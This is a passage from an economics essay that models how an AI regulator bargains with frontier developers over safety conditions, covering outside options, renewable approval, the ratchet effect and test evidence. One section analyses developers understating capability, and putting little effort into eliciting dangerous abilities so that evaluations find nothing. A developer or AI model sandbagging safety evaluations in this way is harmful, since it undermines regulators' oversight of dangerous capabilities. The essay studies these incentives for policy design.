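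Since nobody waits, the regulator can treat its opening demand as final. It demands 9, the capable developer accepts, and the weaker one leaves. The regulator gets 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 on average, whether it reviews its conditions yearly or daily. The two-type formula in Hwang and Li (2013), *Coasian Bargaining with An Arriving Outside Option*, implies that the regulator demands 9 if more than a third of developers are capable, and otherwise demands 3 from everyone.

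The capable developer would be better off without the outside option. If nobody could leave, it would keep nearly 6 under daily review instead of 1. A developer that stays in the talks is probably weak when nobody can leave, but probably capable when developers can leave, which economists call *positive selection*.

*From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop* (Tirole, 2016) gives conditions under which positive selection makes the best plan under commitment time-consistent, meaning that the proposer would choose the same plan again later. Suppose developers' values range evenly from 0 to 10, and those that refuse a demand of 5 leave for good, so only values from 5 to 10 remain. If the regulator then raised its demand to 6, it would lose a fifth of the remaining developers and get an average of 4.8 from the group instead of 5, so it has no reason to change its demand. The paper also identifies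 cases in which time consistency fails despite positive selection.

### How fragile is the result?

According to Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, the outside option only has to be worth more than zero. If leaving were worth 0.01, the regulator would demand 9.99. That is hard to believe of real companies. The weaker developer leaves at once only because it would lose a little by staying another round, and under daily review that loss is about 0.003 even if leaving is worth 1. Chang and colleagues show that the argument can fail if developers sometimes ignore very small losses. Shorter review cycles make these losses smaller, so the result is least reliable when reviews are frequent, which is when a regulator would need it most.

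In their laboratory experiment, buyers with low values left immediately, as predicted. But more than 15% of buyers refused the offer and stayed, and sellers earned less when buyers had an outside option.

The developer must also be able to leave at any moment. Hwang and Li studied an outside option that arrives at a random time. Between two daily reviews it will probably not arrive, so the developer has to stay for another round anyway, and the regulator is again tempted to soften. As offers become very frequent, the opening demand approaches

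4 − [*μ* / (*μ* + *r*)] × 1,

where *μ* is the number of times a year the option would arrive on average, *r* is the decay rate and 1 is the value of leaving. If the developer needs a month on average to find an alternative and the decay rate is 100% a year, the demand is about 3.08. The regulator does worse than if the developer could never leave.

This is the only equilibrium if the regulator sees the option arrive. If it can't, other equilibria may exist, including some in which the regulator does much better. If the option arrives visibly within a round before the regulator makes its offer, the regulator may prefer to wait for it and then demand 9, which in the example would yield about 5.8 after allowing for the delay.

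A regulator this strong might also get no applicants. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, points out that a party that knows its own type and can leave before the talks begin would never enter them. The weaker developer expects at most 1 from the talks, and would get 1 sooner by staying away. If the weaker developer stays away, the capable developer can also expect at most 1. Developers might still apply if they learned the value of approval only during the talks, or if they could sometimes make offers themselves.

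In Fanning's own model, both sides name their terms and wait for the other to give in, and each has a very small chance of never giving in. With a wide range of developer values, the regulator can demand at most about the lowest value of leaving or half the lowest value of approval, whichever is larger. If approval is worth between 4 and 10 and leaving is worth 1, the limit is 2. Board and Pycia's regulator would demand 4.5 if the approval values are evenly spread. If leaving is worth 3 instead, Fanning's limit rises to 3 and Board and Pycia's demand falls to 3.5, so in Fanning's model a better alternative for the developer can allow the regulator to demand more.

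Some developers, such as a startup whose customers are all in one country, may have no outside option. Fanning notes that Board and Pycia's game then has several equilibria. In some, the regulator can insist on its opening demand, and in others its demands are low and falling.

Even when exit works as Board and Pycia describe, commitment can benefit the regulator. Suppose leaving is worth 5 to the capable developer and 1 to the weaker one. Without commitment, the regulator demands 5 and gets 3.5 on average. With commitment, it could demand 5 now and promise to demand only 2.5 from the weaker developer in about five months. The capable developer would gain nothing by waiting for the milder terms, and the regulator's average would rise to 4. *Delay in Selling to Buyers with Outside Options* (Chang, 2016) shows that a proposer without commitment cannot keep such a promise if the other side can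 leave at any time.

### When the regulator can turn to someone else

The proposer may also have alternatives. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1987), in *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Outside Opportunities*, study a seller with one object and many possible buyers. If she loses nothing by switching buyers, she can credibly make each one a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

The closest case in AI is a government with one contract or pilot-scheme place to award. Suppose it demands 10 from one developer after another until a capable one accepts. In the example, its average payoff is 7.9 if each attempt takes a year, 9.7 if it takes 30 days and 9.99 if it takes a day. More frequent offers help the government because each refusal delays it less.

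If switching takes extra time, haggling can return. With 30-day review and an extra delay of one to eight months, the example has both a tough equilibrium, in which the government switches developers after a refusal, and a soft one, in which it stays with the same developer and lowers its demand to 4. Fudenberg and colleagues explain that such expectations can be self-fulfilling. If a buyer expects the seller to end the talks, he accepts more readily, so a refusal is stronger evidence that he places a low value on the object, and the seller has more reason to end the talks. They find the same effect when the seller's alternative is to keep the object for herself.

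A safety regulator can rarely use this kind of competition. It can approve any number of models, so refusing one developer does not free up an approval for another.

### Where can an AI developer go?

Companies have kept AI products out of a jurisdiction or delayed them there. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because it found the rules unpredictable. When it published the weights of Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for the multimodal versions excluded companies based in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot in most of the world in May 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. Apple, citing competition law, kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after its US release.

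These disputes concerned privacy and competition more than dangerous capabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about safety conditions. They show that large companies can do without a major market for a while.

Which developers leave depends on how much approval adds to what they can get elsewhere. In the example, leaving is worth the same to both types, so the weaker one leaves. But a capable model may be worth far more than a weak one in other countries or inside the firm, where it can write code or speed up research. Suppose these uses are worth 9.5 to the capable developer and 1 to the weaker one. Approval then adds 0.5 for the capable developer and 3 for the weaker one. The regulator's best choice is to demand 3, which only the weaker developer accepts. The regulator keeps its terms but loses the 70% of developers with the most capable models.

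The regulator may also suffer harm from a model it did not approve. People at home can download weights that a company has released abroad, and an accident inside a laboratory can affect people outside it. In the original example, suppose each departure does the regulator harm *h*. A demand of 9 brings in 6.3 − 0.3*h* on average, and a demand of 3 still brings in 3. If *h* is above 11, the regulator does better to demand 3 and keep every developer, as it would if it could commit.

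### Deploying while the talks continue

Bard and Apple Intelligence launched elsewhere first and reached Europe later, so their makers did not have to give up a European launch to offer them in other markets. Board and Pycia's argument does not apply to a developer in this position, because the developer can use its alternative without ending talks with the regulator.

Suppose again that the alternative is worth 1 in total, but the developer now earns it gradually until it accepts an offer. It will still tolerate a strictness of at most 9 or 3, depending on its type. Staying in the talks no longer delays the alternative, so the weaker developer has no reason to leave. The original Coase argument therefore applies with values of 9 and 3. The table shows the outcome when offers are very frequent and the decay rate is 100% a year.

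| Developer's alternative | Outcome | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both types accept about 4 | 4.00 |
| Worth 1, available at once, ends the talks | Capable type accepts 9, weaker type leaves | 6.30 |
| Worth 1, visibly arrives after a month on average, ends the talks | Both types accept about 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Worth 1, earned while talks continue | Both types accept about 3 | 3.00 |

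Most of an AI developer's alternatives probably belong in the last row. A company can release a model abroad or use it internally and still seek approval at home. Publishing the weights is closer to a true exit because the company cannot take them back.

The developer may also earn much more than 1 while it waits. A staggered release, like the one the US administration requested for GPT-5.6, lets it earn from the customers already approved. If it earns a share *a* of the model's full value during the talks, approval adds only the remaining 1 − *a*. Every demand in the two-type example then shrinks in the same proportion.

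| Share of value earned during talks | Opening demand, 30-day review | Average payoff, 30-day review | Average payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.91 | 4.30 | 7.00 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 2.15 | 3.50 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes a developer that can deploy fully, with no new conditions, until it agrees to some. If it accepts strictness *s* today, it gets *v* − *s*. If it waits one round and then accepts *s*′, it gets (1 − δ)*v* from deployment in the meantime and δ(*v* − *s*′) afterwards, for a total of *v* − δ*s*′. Both payoffs include the full *v*, so it cancels out of the comparison. Capable and weaker developers therefore compare the two offers in the same way, and both do best by never accepting any burden.

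The skimming result depends on high-value types losing more by waiting than low-value types, as Fudenberg and colleagues explain. That condition fails when the developer can leave or deploy while it waits, so the regulator learns nothing about the developer from a refusal. Longer review intervals do not help, and neither does a binding promise never to soften the terms. The regulator first needs the legal power to stop or restrict deployment during the talks.

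The order in which developers settle can reverse if the capable ones earn more while they wait. Suppose a capable developer gets 80% of its model's value from internal use and foreign sales, while the weaker one earns nothing before approval. Approval then adds 2 for the capable developer and 4 for the weaker one. The capable developer now holds out longer, and under frequent review the demand falls to about 2 for everyone. If the capable developer earned 60% instead, approval would add 4 for both types, and the regulator could not tell them apart with any sequence of demands.

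A regulator could try to create a true exit itself. Nava and Schiraldi (2018), in *Differentiated Durable Goods Monopoly*, study a seller with several varieties of a product. As Fanning explains, she can offer one variety cheaply, which gives buyers an outside option and lets her keep a high price on another. An AI regulator might likewise allow any developer a small release with no conditions, worth 1 to the developer, and demand 9 for a full release. The weaker developer would take the small release and the capable one would accept the 9. This works only if a developer that takes the small release gives up the full one for good. If it could apply for the full release later, it would earn money while the talks continued, and the regulator could again expect only about 3.

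## What if approval is temporary and conditions are reopened at every review?

In the examples so far, a developer that accepts an offer never has to bargain over that approval again. A regulator can also approve a model for one review cycle at a time and set new conditions at each renewal, which is more like renting than selling. Under permanent approval, a developer refuses strict terms because it hopes for milder ones. Renewable approval gives it another reason to refuse, because accepting strict terms shows that it can bear them, and the regulator may then demand more at the next review.

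Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and it was a familiar problem in planned economies. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole) explains that the planner typically revised a firm's incentive scheme in light of its performance. Managers then had a reason not to perform too well. Workers react the same way. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventory so as not to look too productive.

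### Why a firm hides its strength

Laffont and Tirole study a regulator and a firm over two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulator sees only the firm's costs, which also depend on how hard its managers work. The regulator rewards low costs, and it uses what it learns in the first period to set the reward scheme for the second. If the regulator could commit to ignoring what it learns, it would do best to offer the same scheme in both periods. Without that commitment, a firm that has revealed its efficiency makes no profit in the second period.

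When efficiency can take any value within a range, no first-period scheme can make every firm reveal how efficient it is. Suppose that effort *e* costs the managers *e*²/2 and that the firm gains 1 for each unit by which it cuts its costs. It chooses an effort of 1. If it instead imitates a firm whose costs are 0.1 higher, it loses only 0.005 in the first period, because the effort it saves makes up for most of the lost reward. But the regulator then expects too little of it in the second period, which is worth 0.095 to the firm.

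The regulator could pay the efficient firm a bonus of about 0.09 for revealing itself. But the firm with slightly higher costs could then do what economists call "take the money and run". It could work harder for one period at a net loss of 0.005, collect the bonus and leave before the regulator raised its expectations.

The regulator may still be able to sort developers into broad groups. Laffont and Tirole show that, with effort costs of this kind, the cost levels chosen by any two groups must differ by at least δ times the cost reduction from an efficient amount of effort. This minimum gap is wider if the second period follows sooner, because δ is then larger.

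They give two reasons why a regulator may be unable to promise to ignore what it learns, and both apply to AI. One administration cannot bind the next, and nobody can write a contract for technologies that do not exist yet.

### The example with renewable approval

Suppose the values of 10 and 4 now refer to a single review cycle. A shorter cycle is worth less money, but the ratio between the two types' values stays the same, so these numbers can stand for a cycle of any length.

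If a capable developer accepts a demand *x* above 4, the regulator knows its type and demands 10 in every later cycle. The developer gets 10 − *x* now and nothing afterwards. If it refuses, the regulator takes it for a weaker developer and demands 4 from the next cycle on. Refusing is therefore worth 6 in each later cycle, or 6δ/(1 − δ) today. The capable developer accepts only if

10 − *x* ≥ 6δ/(1 − δ).

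The demand must exceed 4, because otherwise the weaker developer would accept it too. That leaves less than 6 on the left-hand side, so the two types can separate only if δ is below one half. If value decays at a rate of 1 a year, review cycles must therefore be longer than about eight months.

| Review interval | Strictest first demand a capable developer accepts | Regulator's average payoff, renewable approval | Regulator's average payoff, permanent approval |
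|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 9.06 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| One year | 6.51 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Nine months | 4.63 | 5.58 | 5.58 |
| Six months | 0.75 | 4.00 | 5.18 |
| 90 days | −11.5 | 4.00 | 4.73 |
| 30 days | −60.0 | 4.00 | 4.30 |

Under yearly review, the regulator first demands 6.51, which only capable developers accept. From then on it demands 10 from them and 4 from the others. The regulator does exactly as well as under permanent approval, because the lower first demand offsets the higher ones later.

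When review cycles are shorter than about eight months, the regulator's payoff drops from 5.5 to 4. Under six-month review, the regulator would have to lower its first demand to 0.75 to persuade a capable developer to reveal itself. The weaker developer would also accept that offer, gain 3.25, and drop out at the next review, when the regulator demanded 10. Under monthly review, the regulator would have to pay the developer 60, six times what a cycle is worth even to the capable developer.

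The regulator therefore demands 4 from everyone at every review and never learns which developers are capable. Frequent review also led to lenient terms under permanent approval, but there the regulator learned each developer's type within a few rounds. Under renewable approval, developers do not reveal their type because the regulator could act on it at later reviews.

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) analysed this kind of rental. As restated in *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024), the seller charges the low price until close to the end if δ is above one half and there are many periods. Near the end, a capable buyer has little to lose in later periods by revealing that it is capable. In the example, separation is possible at any review interval when two cycles remain, but with three remaining it requires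 cycles longer than about six months.

In 1993, Schmidt extended the result from two types to any finite number, but only for equilibria in which past behaviour matters solely through what it reveals. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) describes his proof as treating the buyer's refusals as a way of building a reputation for having the lowest valuation.

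### Renting to strangers

Renting is a well-known way for a seller to escape the Coase problem, but it works only if the seller doesn't recognise its customers. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Liang's lecture note on Hart and Tirole's paper, compares the two cases. If customers are anonymous, a seller that rents earns as much as one that can commit. If the seller recognises them, it earns less by renting than by selling.

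A seller can therefore lose money by recognising its customers. In the two-period model of Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, with valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1 and almost no discounting, a seller that cannot recognise its customers charges one half in both periods and earns 0.50 in total. If it can recognise them, it earns only 0.45, because some customers don't buy in the first period so that they can get a better price in the second. In a related result, a discussion paper co-written by Resende reports that a monopolist with only coarse information about its customers makes less profit as its price commitments get shorter.

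An AI regulator knows which developer it is dealing with, but it could imitate the anonymous case by setting one rule for all developers, regardless of what each has accepted before. That might work in an industry with hundreds of firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Each can expect its own answer to affect the next version of the rule, so it still has a reason to look weak.

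### Long approvals that can be renegotiated

The regulator could instead grant approval for many cycles on fixed conditions that change only if both sides agree. A capable developer can then safely reveal that it is capable, because it can insist on the original terms. If it refuses the initial offer, the best it can expect is a long approval at 4 per cycle, starting one cycle later, so it will accept up to 10 − 6δ per cycle, or 4.47 under 30-day review.

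This limit is the same as the one in the second-to-last round under permanent approval. Hart and Tirole found that long-term contracts of this kind are closely related to the sale of a durable good, and in the two-type case the seller earns the same profit from either. The regulator would therefore get the payoffs in the last column of the table. Giving up the power to tighten conditions unilaterally would raise its average payoff from 4 to 5.18 under six-month review, but only to 4.30 under 30-day review.

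A safety regulator may have good reasons not to make that trade. These models assume that the developer's type never changes and that no new danger is discovered. In practice, a regulator grants short approvals partly because an AI system may turn out to be more dangerous than anyone expected.

Renegotiation need not bring back the full Coase result. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2021), the seller decides in each period whether to keep the existing contract or replace it. The buyer reports its valuation to the contract, and the seller does not see the report. The contract sets later terms according to the report, so the seller expects to earn more by keeping it than by replacing it with a low price for everyone. The seller's payoff stays above the low valuation by a fixed margin, however patient the parties are. For an AI regulator,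 the equivalent would be a system that applied the right conditions to each developer without revealing the developer's type to officials. That might be possible if the condition were a fee, but it is hard to imagine for safety conditions that officials have to enforce.

*Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a party that offers contracts and privately knows how far it can bind itself. It finds that the outcome is the same as if the party had the least commitment power. A regulator that intends to keep its word would then gain nothing from that intention if developers could not verify it. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li 2026) finds that a data broker offering full menus immediately gets the payoff it would get with commitment. As with the earlier menus of conditions, this depends on accepted terms being final, so the buyer has no reason to fear what the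 broker learns.

### Offering permanent and temporary approval together

*Screening by mode of trade* (Beccuti and Möller, 2021) considers a seller that offers both a sale and a rental. Customers with high valuations buy, and those with low valuations rent. In the paper's two-period model, this menu can be the best one when the seller is more patient than its customers and future trade may fall through.

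The risk that renewal fails matters because capable developers lose more from it than weaker ones. Suppose that under 30-day review, one renewal in 100 fails for good because of, say, a court ruling or a change of law. When that happens, a capable developer that renews at 4 loses a gain of 6 per cycle, while the weaker one loses nothing. The capable developer would therefore accept about 4.6 per cycle for an approval that cannot lapse, and the weaker one would not. Offering such an approval lets the regulator tell the two types apart under monthly review, which it could not do with renewable approval alone. However, the regulator then gives its most secure approvals to the developers with the most capable models, which it may most want to revisit.

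A patient regulator might also learn more from renewals than from permanent approvals. In *Dynamic adverse selection with a patient seller*, Beccuti and Möller (2018) find that a seller who is more patient than the buyer learns more by renting than by selling. The best rental scheme lets the buyer choose between certain delivery and delivery by lottery, whereas lotteries added nothing for permanent approval.

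### When a refusal ends the relationship

A developer in Hart and Tirole's rental game can refuse one offer and return for the next. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) studies a firm and a worker whose relationship ends permanently if the worker rejects every contract offered. Each contract lasts one period and specifies a payment and the quality of the work.

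Their model fits the earlier example, in which a package set both customer access and oversight. A capable developer gained 6 from each million customers and a weaker one gained 4. If the regulator knew each developer's type, it would allow the capable one 6 million customers and the weaker one 4 million, and leave neither any profit. Suppose these figures now apply to each review cycle, and no developer can serve more than 6 million customers.

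Each extra million customers is worth 2 more to the capable developer than to the weaker one, so a capable developer that passes as weak can keep 2 × 4 = 8 in every later cycle. The regulator can discourage this by making the first-cycle packages very different. At the extreme, it allows the capable developer 6 million customers and the weaker one none, a difference worth 2 × 6 = 12. The regulator can therefore separate the two types while keeping both in the relationship only if 8δ/(1 − δ) is at most 12, which means δ can be at most 0.6. This matches the general threshold in Gerardi and Maestri, 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the weaker type's efficient quantity as a share of the maximum, here two thirds. The shortest workable cycle is about six months, compared with eight for all-or-nothing approval.

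As reviews become very frequent, only two outcomes remain. If capable developers are rare, the regulator gives everyone the weaker developer's package and learns nothing. If they are common, it offers only the capable developer's package, and the weaker developers leave immediately. In the example, the first option brings in 8 per cycle and the second 18 from each capable developer, so the regulator excludes weaker developers if more than 44% of developers are capable. When half are capable, it gets 9 on average, compared with 10 under commitment.

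Suppose approval is all-or-nothing and is worth 10 to capable developers and 4 to the rest. If a refusal ends the relationship, the regulator regains its full power. It can demand 10 at every review, and a capable developer gains nothing by refusing. When 70% of developers are capable, the regulator gets 7 per cycle, whether reviews are yearly or daily. If developers can come back after refusing, it gets only 4 per cycle under frequent review.

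A company whose approval lapses can normally apply again, so a permanent break is probably the less realistic assumption. Gerardi and Maestri also analyse a version in which the firm can rehire the worker. If the parties are patient and the relationship has no fixed end, many outcomes are possible, including one in which the firm gets nearly the payoff it would get if it could commit to future terms. Hart and Tirole's bleaker result applies to a long series of renewals that eventually ends. If renewals are open-ended, the outcome may depend heavily on what developers expect to happen after they accept a strict demand.

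### When does a developer gain by understating capability?

A developer holding out under permanent approval keeps its model off the market, and everyone can see it waiting. Under renewable approval, it can instead understate the model's capability and deploy at once on terms meant for a weaker model. If the more capable model is also more dangerous, understatement releases that danger under conditions that are too mild, rather than delaying it as holding out does.

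To hide capability, a developer may have to disable features or keep its best model for internal use. Let *c* be the gain it loses this way in each cycle. If a capable developer reveals its full capability while the regulator still demands 4, it gains 6 in this cycle and nothing afterwards. If it keeps hiding, it gains 6 − *c* in every cycle, for a total of (6 − *c*)/(1 − δ). Hiding yields more whenever *c* is less than 6δ. The developer would give up as much as 37% of its gain per cycle to keep hiding under yearly review, 92% under 30-day review and 99.7% under daily review.

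Approving each model permanently does not remove this incentive if the regulator uses what it learns from one model to judge the developer's next. A decay rate of 10% a year then fits better than 100%, as with a licence for the whole company. At that rate, a capable developer would reveal itself only if reviews were about seven years apart. Reviews could be more frequent if a developer's past were a poor guide to its future. If new models reshuffled developers' positions every two years on average, reviews about 14 months apart would be enough. Laffont and Tirole show that when a firm's efficiency is almost the same in both periods, the regulator still does better by treating all firms alike than by fully separating them.

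Competition discourages developers from understating what their models can do. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with an agent in a model by Bengt Holmström, who tries to look able because employers compete for him and pay according to past performance. AI developers are in both positions. They publish benchmark scores to win customers and investors, so they can hardly tell a regulator that a model is bad at coding while advertising that it is good. They can much more easily understate abilities that few customers pay for, such as helping with biological weapons, or the abilities of models they use only internally.

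Some developers disclose dangerous capabilities anyway, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model. Pressure for government-monitored testing followed. That may have been a sensible response to the danger, but other developers could also learn from it that disclosure brings stricter conditions.

The ratchet effect can arise even when the developer does not know its own type. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* notes that it also arises in regulation when the effects of a new technology are uncertain. In work by Bhaskar that Gerardi and Maestri describe, worker and employer are at first equally unsure how difficult a job is, and the employer cannot see how much effort the worker makes. A worker who makes little effort can make the job look more difficult than it is and get easier terms later. A developer could likewise put little effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities and then truthfully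 report that it had found none.

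## Can tests and incidents replace what the offers no longer reveal?

A regulator can also learn about a model from evaluations, incident reports and users' complaints, which keep arriving while it negotiates. This outside evidence matters more when reviews are frequent, because the regulator then learns little it can still use from refusals. But less of this evidence arrives during a shorter review cycle.

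### How much can one cycle reveal?

Suppose a risky model averages six detectable incidents a year and a safe one averages two, at random times. The chance of 90 days without an incident is about 23% for the risky model and 61% for the safe one, so that result is about 2.7 times as likely with the safe model. The chance of a week without an incident is about 89% for the risky model and 96% for the safe one, so that result is only about 1.08 times as likely with the safe model.

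If the regulator starts by thinking that the two are equally likely, a clean quarter makes it 73% sure that the model is safe, and a clean week makes it 52% sure. But each clean week multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 1.08, so thirteen clean weeks bring them to 1.08 to the power of 13, or about 2.7 to 1, the same as one clean quarter.

A regulator that reviews weekly therefore loses no evidence if it keeps a running total, but it does if it bases each decision on that week's evidence alone. If it permanently relaxes its conditions after one clean week, 89% of risky models will qualify at the first review, compared with 23% under quarterly review. If it wants to be 70% sure before relaxing them and judges each week on its own, it will never relax them.

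Incidents are just as easy to misread. A single incident in a week is about 2.8 times as likely with a risky model as with a safe one. A single incident in 90 days is only 1.1 times as likely, because the days without incidents are evidence of safety that nearly cancels it out. About four in ten safe models have at least one incident in a quarter, so a regulator that tightened its terms after every week with an incident would penalise many of them.

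The number of incidents also depends on how much a system is used. If a tenth of customers have access and incidents fall in proportion, 90 days without an incident provide only as much evidence as nine such days under full release.

### When evidence trickles in

A regulator that keeps a perfect running total of the evidence still has to bargain as the evidence comes in. Daley and Green (2018), in *Bargaining and News*, study a buyer who makes frequent offers to a seller with private information while both watch public evidence about the seller's type accumulate. In one of their examples, a large firm that wants to acquire a startup learns about its technology during the talks. The evidence is a noisy signal that drifts toward the truth, so it reveals the seller's type only gradually.

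Their model fits the earlier example, in which the eager developers, 70% of the total, had dangerous AI models. Reluctant developers had safe ones but needed leniency of 10. Approving an eager developer was worth 6 to the regulator, and approving a reluctant one was worth 12.

With evidence, the regulator offers 10 only once it is confident enough that the model is safe. Until then it makes smaller offers, which eager developers gradually accept. The table applies Daley and Green's formulas to the example, with continuous offers and value decaying at 100% a year.

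| Public evidence during the talks | Confidence needed before offering 10 | Opening leniency | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 3.60 | 1.32 |
| Almost pure noise | 67% | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| About as informative as the incident record | 88% | 6.08 | 0.15 |
| Ten times as informative | 98% | 6.03 | 0.46 |
| Conclusive almost at once | Nearly 100% | 6.00 | 0.60 |

In this example, the regulator is worse off with gradual evidence than with none, however good the evidence is. Without evidence, it could hold out for about a year because its confidence stayed at exactly 67%, where it would only break even by offering 10. Even a little news moves its confidence away from that point, and the regulator is again tempted to settle. Daley and Green point out that this result depends on the order of limits, because their model makes offers continuous before it makes the news weak.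 A regulator with weekly reviews and almost no news would be closer to the first row.

The regulator's opening offer of 6.08 is also more than the 6 that approving an eager developer is worth to it. The regulator loses a little whenever a developer accepts, but it makes the offer because a refusal would raise its confidence that the model is safe. Daley and Green call this costly experimentation. The expected loss from acceptances exactly offsets the expected gain from refusals, so the regulator gets the same 0.15 that it would get if leniency were fixed at 10 and it could choose only when to approve, and only the eager developer gains from the bargaining.

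Evidence is worth more to a regulator that can commit. Such a regulator would offer eager developers about 0.06 immediately and make everyone else wait until the chance of a safe model, judged from the evidence alone and not from their refusal, reached about 95%. This plan yields 4.31, compared with 4.20 from a single final offer without evidence.

All this assumes that the regulator would lose by giving a dangerous model the mildest terms. If it would gain from approving every model on those terms, Daley and Green show that it does so immediately, however informative the evidence would have been. No test result could change its decision, so it has no reason to wait for one, and the Coase result holds in full. If it would lose on a dangerous model, there is delay, but the regulator still gains nothing from being able to revise its offers.

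### When one event settles the question

Some evidence arrives all at once, such as a conclusive test, a leaked internal document or a serious accident. Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2010), in *Bargaining with Arrival of New Traders*, analyse talks that can be interrupted at a random time by an outside event, such as the arrival of a new trader or a piece of information. They find that delay persists even when offers are very frequent, and that the seller slowly screens out the buyers with higher valuations. But the seller earns only what it would get by waiting for the event.

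The Coase result therefore holds only in part. The talks no longer end at once, but the proposer still gains nothing from the offers, and all its leverage comes from the event.

That leverage can be considerable. If a conclusive result arrives *λ* times a year on average and value decays at 100% a year, a regulator that waits for one keeps a share *λ*/(1 + *λ*) of what it could get by knowing the type. Daley and Green find the same rule in their two-type model when gradual evidence is negligible, except that the regulator approves everyone immediately if that yields more.

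| Average wait for a conclusive result | Private values (10 and 4) | Eager developer has the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.10 | 2.40 |
| Three months | 6.56 | 3.84 |
| One month | 7.57 | 4.43 |
| No result, but a binding final offer | 7.00 | 4.20 |

A regulator that expects a conclusive test result within about a month does better than one that can commit but has no test. It doesn't need commitment to use the result, because once it knows the developer's type, it has nothing left to screen for. The prospect of a result also weakens the developer's position. When the average wait is three months, an eager developer with a dangerous model accepts leniency of 1.2, because if it holds out, the test may expose it and leave it with nothing.

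As long as the regulator revises its offers frequently, the exact frequency does not affect any of these payoffs. A regulator in this position would gain more by speeding up its laboratory tests than by lengthening its review cycle.

### When the harm itself changes

Evidence can also concern the world outside the talks. A model that finds security holes does less damage once software makers have fixed those holes, so the harm to the public from approving it falls over time. *Durable goods monopoly with stochastic costs* (Ortner, 2017) studies the equivalent problem for a seller whose production cost changes while it sells.

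Suppose approving any model now does harm of 5, and this harm falls at a continuous rate of 100% a year. As in the first example, capable developers value approval at 10 and weaker ones at 4. The regulator would lose 1 by approving a weaker developer today. Its best choice is to wait about 11 months, until the harm has fallen to 2, and then demand 4.

The capable developer can see that the regulator wants to wait. Holding out would bring the developer a gain of 6 in 11 months, worth 2.4 today, so it accepts a demand of 7.6 now. With 70% capable developers, the regulator's average payoff after subtracting the harm is 2.06, compared with 3.5 under full commitment. The regulator therefore keeps well over half of its leverage even though it can revise its demand at any moment. If the harm were 2 or less at the start, the regulator would immediately demand 4 from every developer.

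The result depends on a clear difference between developer types. If values are spread continuously from 4 to 10, there is always another developer just below the last one that settled, and the regulator is tempted to move on immediately. Ortner's formula then gives a first demand of 5.8 instead of 7.6. After subtracting the harm, the regulator earns 0.8 from a developer that accepts it, the same as it could expect today from the least eager developer. Developers still settle at different times and on different terms, but the regulator can no longer profit from those differences, which is the part of the Coase result that still holds.

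Ortner's main model lets the cost rise as well as fall. With two types, this can cause wasteful delay, because a seller whose cost is near the point where it would serve everyone may wait, hoping the cost rises. For a regulator, a rise in estimated harm would make its refusal to soften its conditions believable again. The regulator could therefore have a perverse reason to postpone a decision when the danger is nearly low enough for general approval.

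### A limited release first

Guerreiro and colleagues propose testing an AI system on a small part of the public, which might let a regulator avoid bargaining over the hidden fact altogether. In their model, neither side knows how much harm the system will do. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, but only the developer knows by how much.

The system can be released to some or all of the population in the first of two periods. A larger release is more likely to produce informative results, but it also exposes more people. In an example with invented numbers, each user gains 1 from the system, and the developer charges a price of 1. The regulator thinks the harm each user causes others is equally likely to be 0.4 or 4.6, an average of 2.5. Both periods count equally. The chance of a clear result rises with the square root of the trial's size and reaches 100% when the trial covers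 20% of the population.

Releasing the system to everyone at once would be a mistake, since the average harm exceeds the gain. The paper's formula puts the ideal trial size at 5% of the population, which gives a 50% chance of a clear result. If the harm turns out to be 0.4, the regulator approves full release. Otherwise it withdraws the system.

Taxes could achieve the same outcome if everyone held the same beliefs. Suppose instead that the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the harm is mild, so it expects average harm of only 0.82. Even if it must pay for harm after it occurs, it expects to make money on each user, so it releases the system to everyone.

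The regulator could instead charge 2.5 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. This prevents an immediate full release, but because the developer still thinks a good result is far more likely than the regulator does, it is willing to pay for a larger trial, covering about 16% of the population. The regulator could correct for this with a higher tax on optimistic developers, but then they would all pretend to be pessimists. A single rate for all developers would be right only on average.

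A direct limit of 5% avoids the problem. Every developer wants a trial at least that large, so they all choose exactly 5%, whatever they believe. In the second period, the regulator acts on the public result and its own judgement. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this rule reaches the social optimum without any information about developers' beliefs.

The rule also requires very little commitment. It is the regulator's best policy in each period taken separately, so the regulator never has to carry out a decision it has come to regret. The regulator needs the legal power to limit the first release and to end it. The release must also be reversible, which rules out publishing the weights. If a release is irreversible, the rule reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid it.

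The model leaves out much of what caused trouble in the bargaining games. Guerreiro and colleagues state that their trial is not meant to screen developers. It produces information that neither side had, whereas a developer that already knew of a danger might try to keep the trial from revealing it. The model also doesn't let developers hold out for a larger trial. If some would find a 5% trial too small to be worthwhile, others could pretend to be among them. The regulator would be tempted to give way, because in the example it gains from any trial covering less than 20% of the population.

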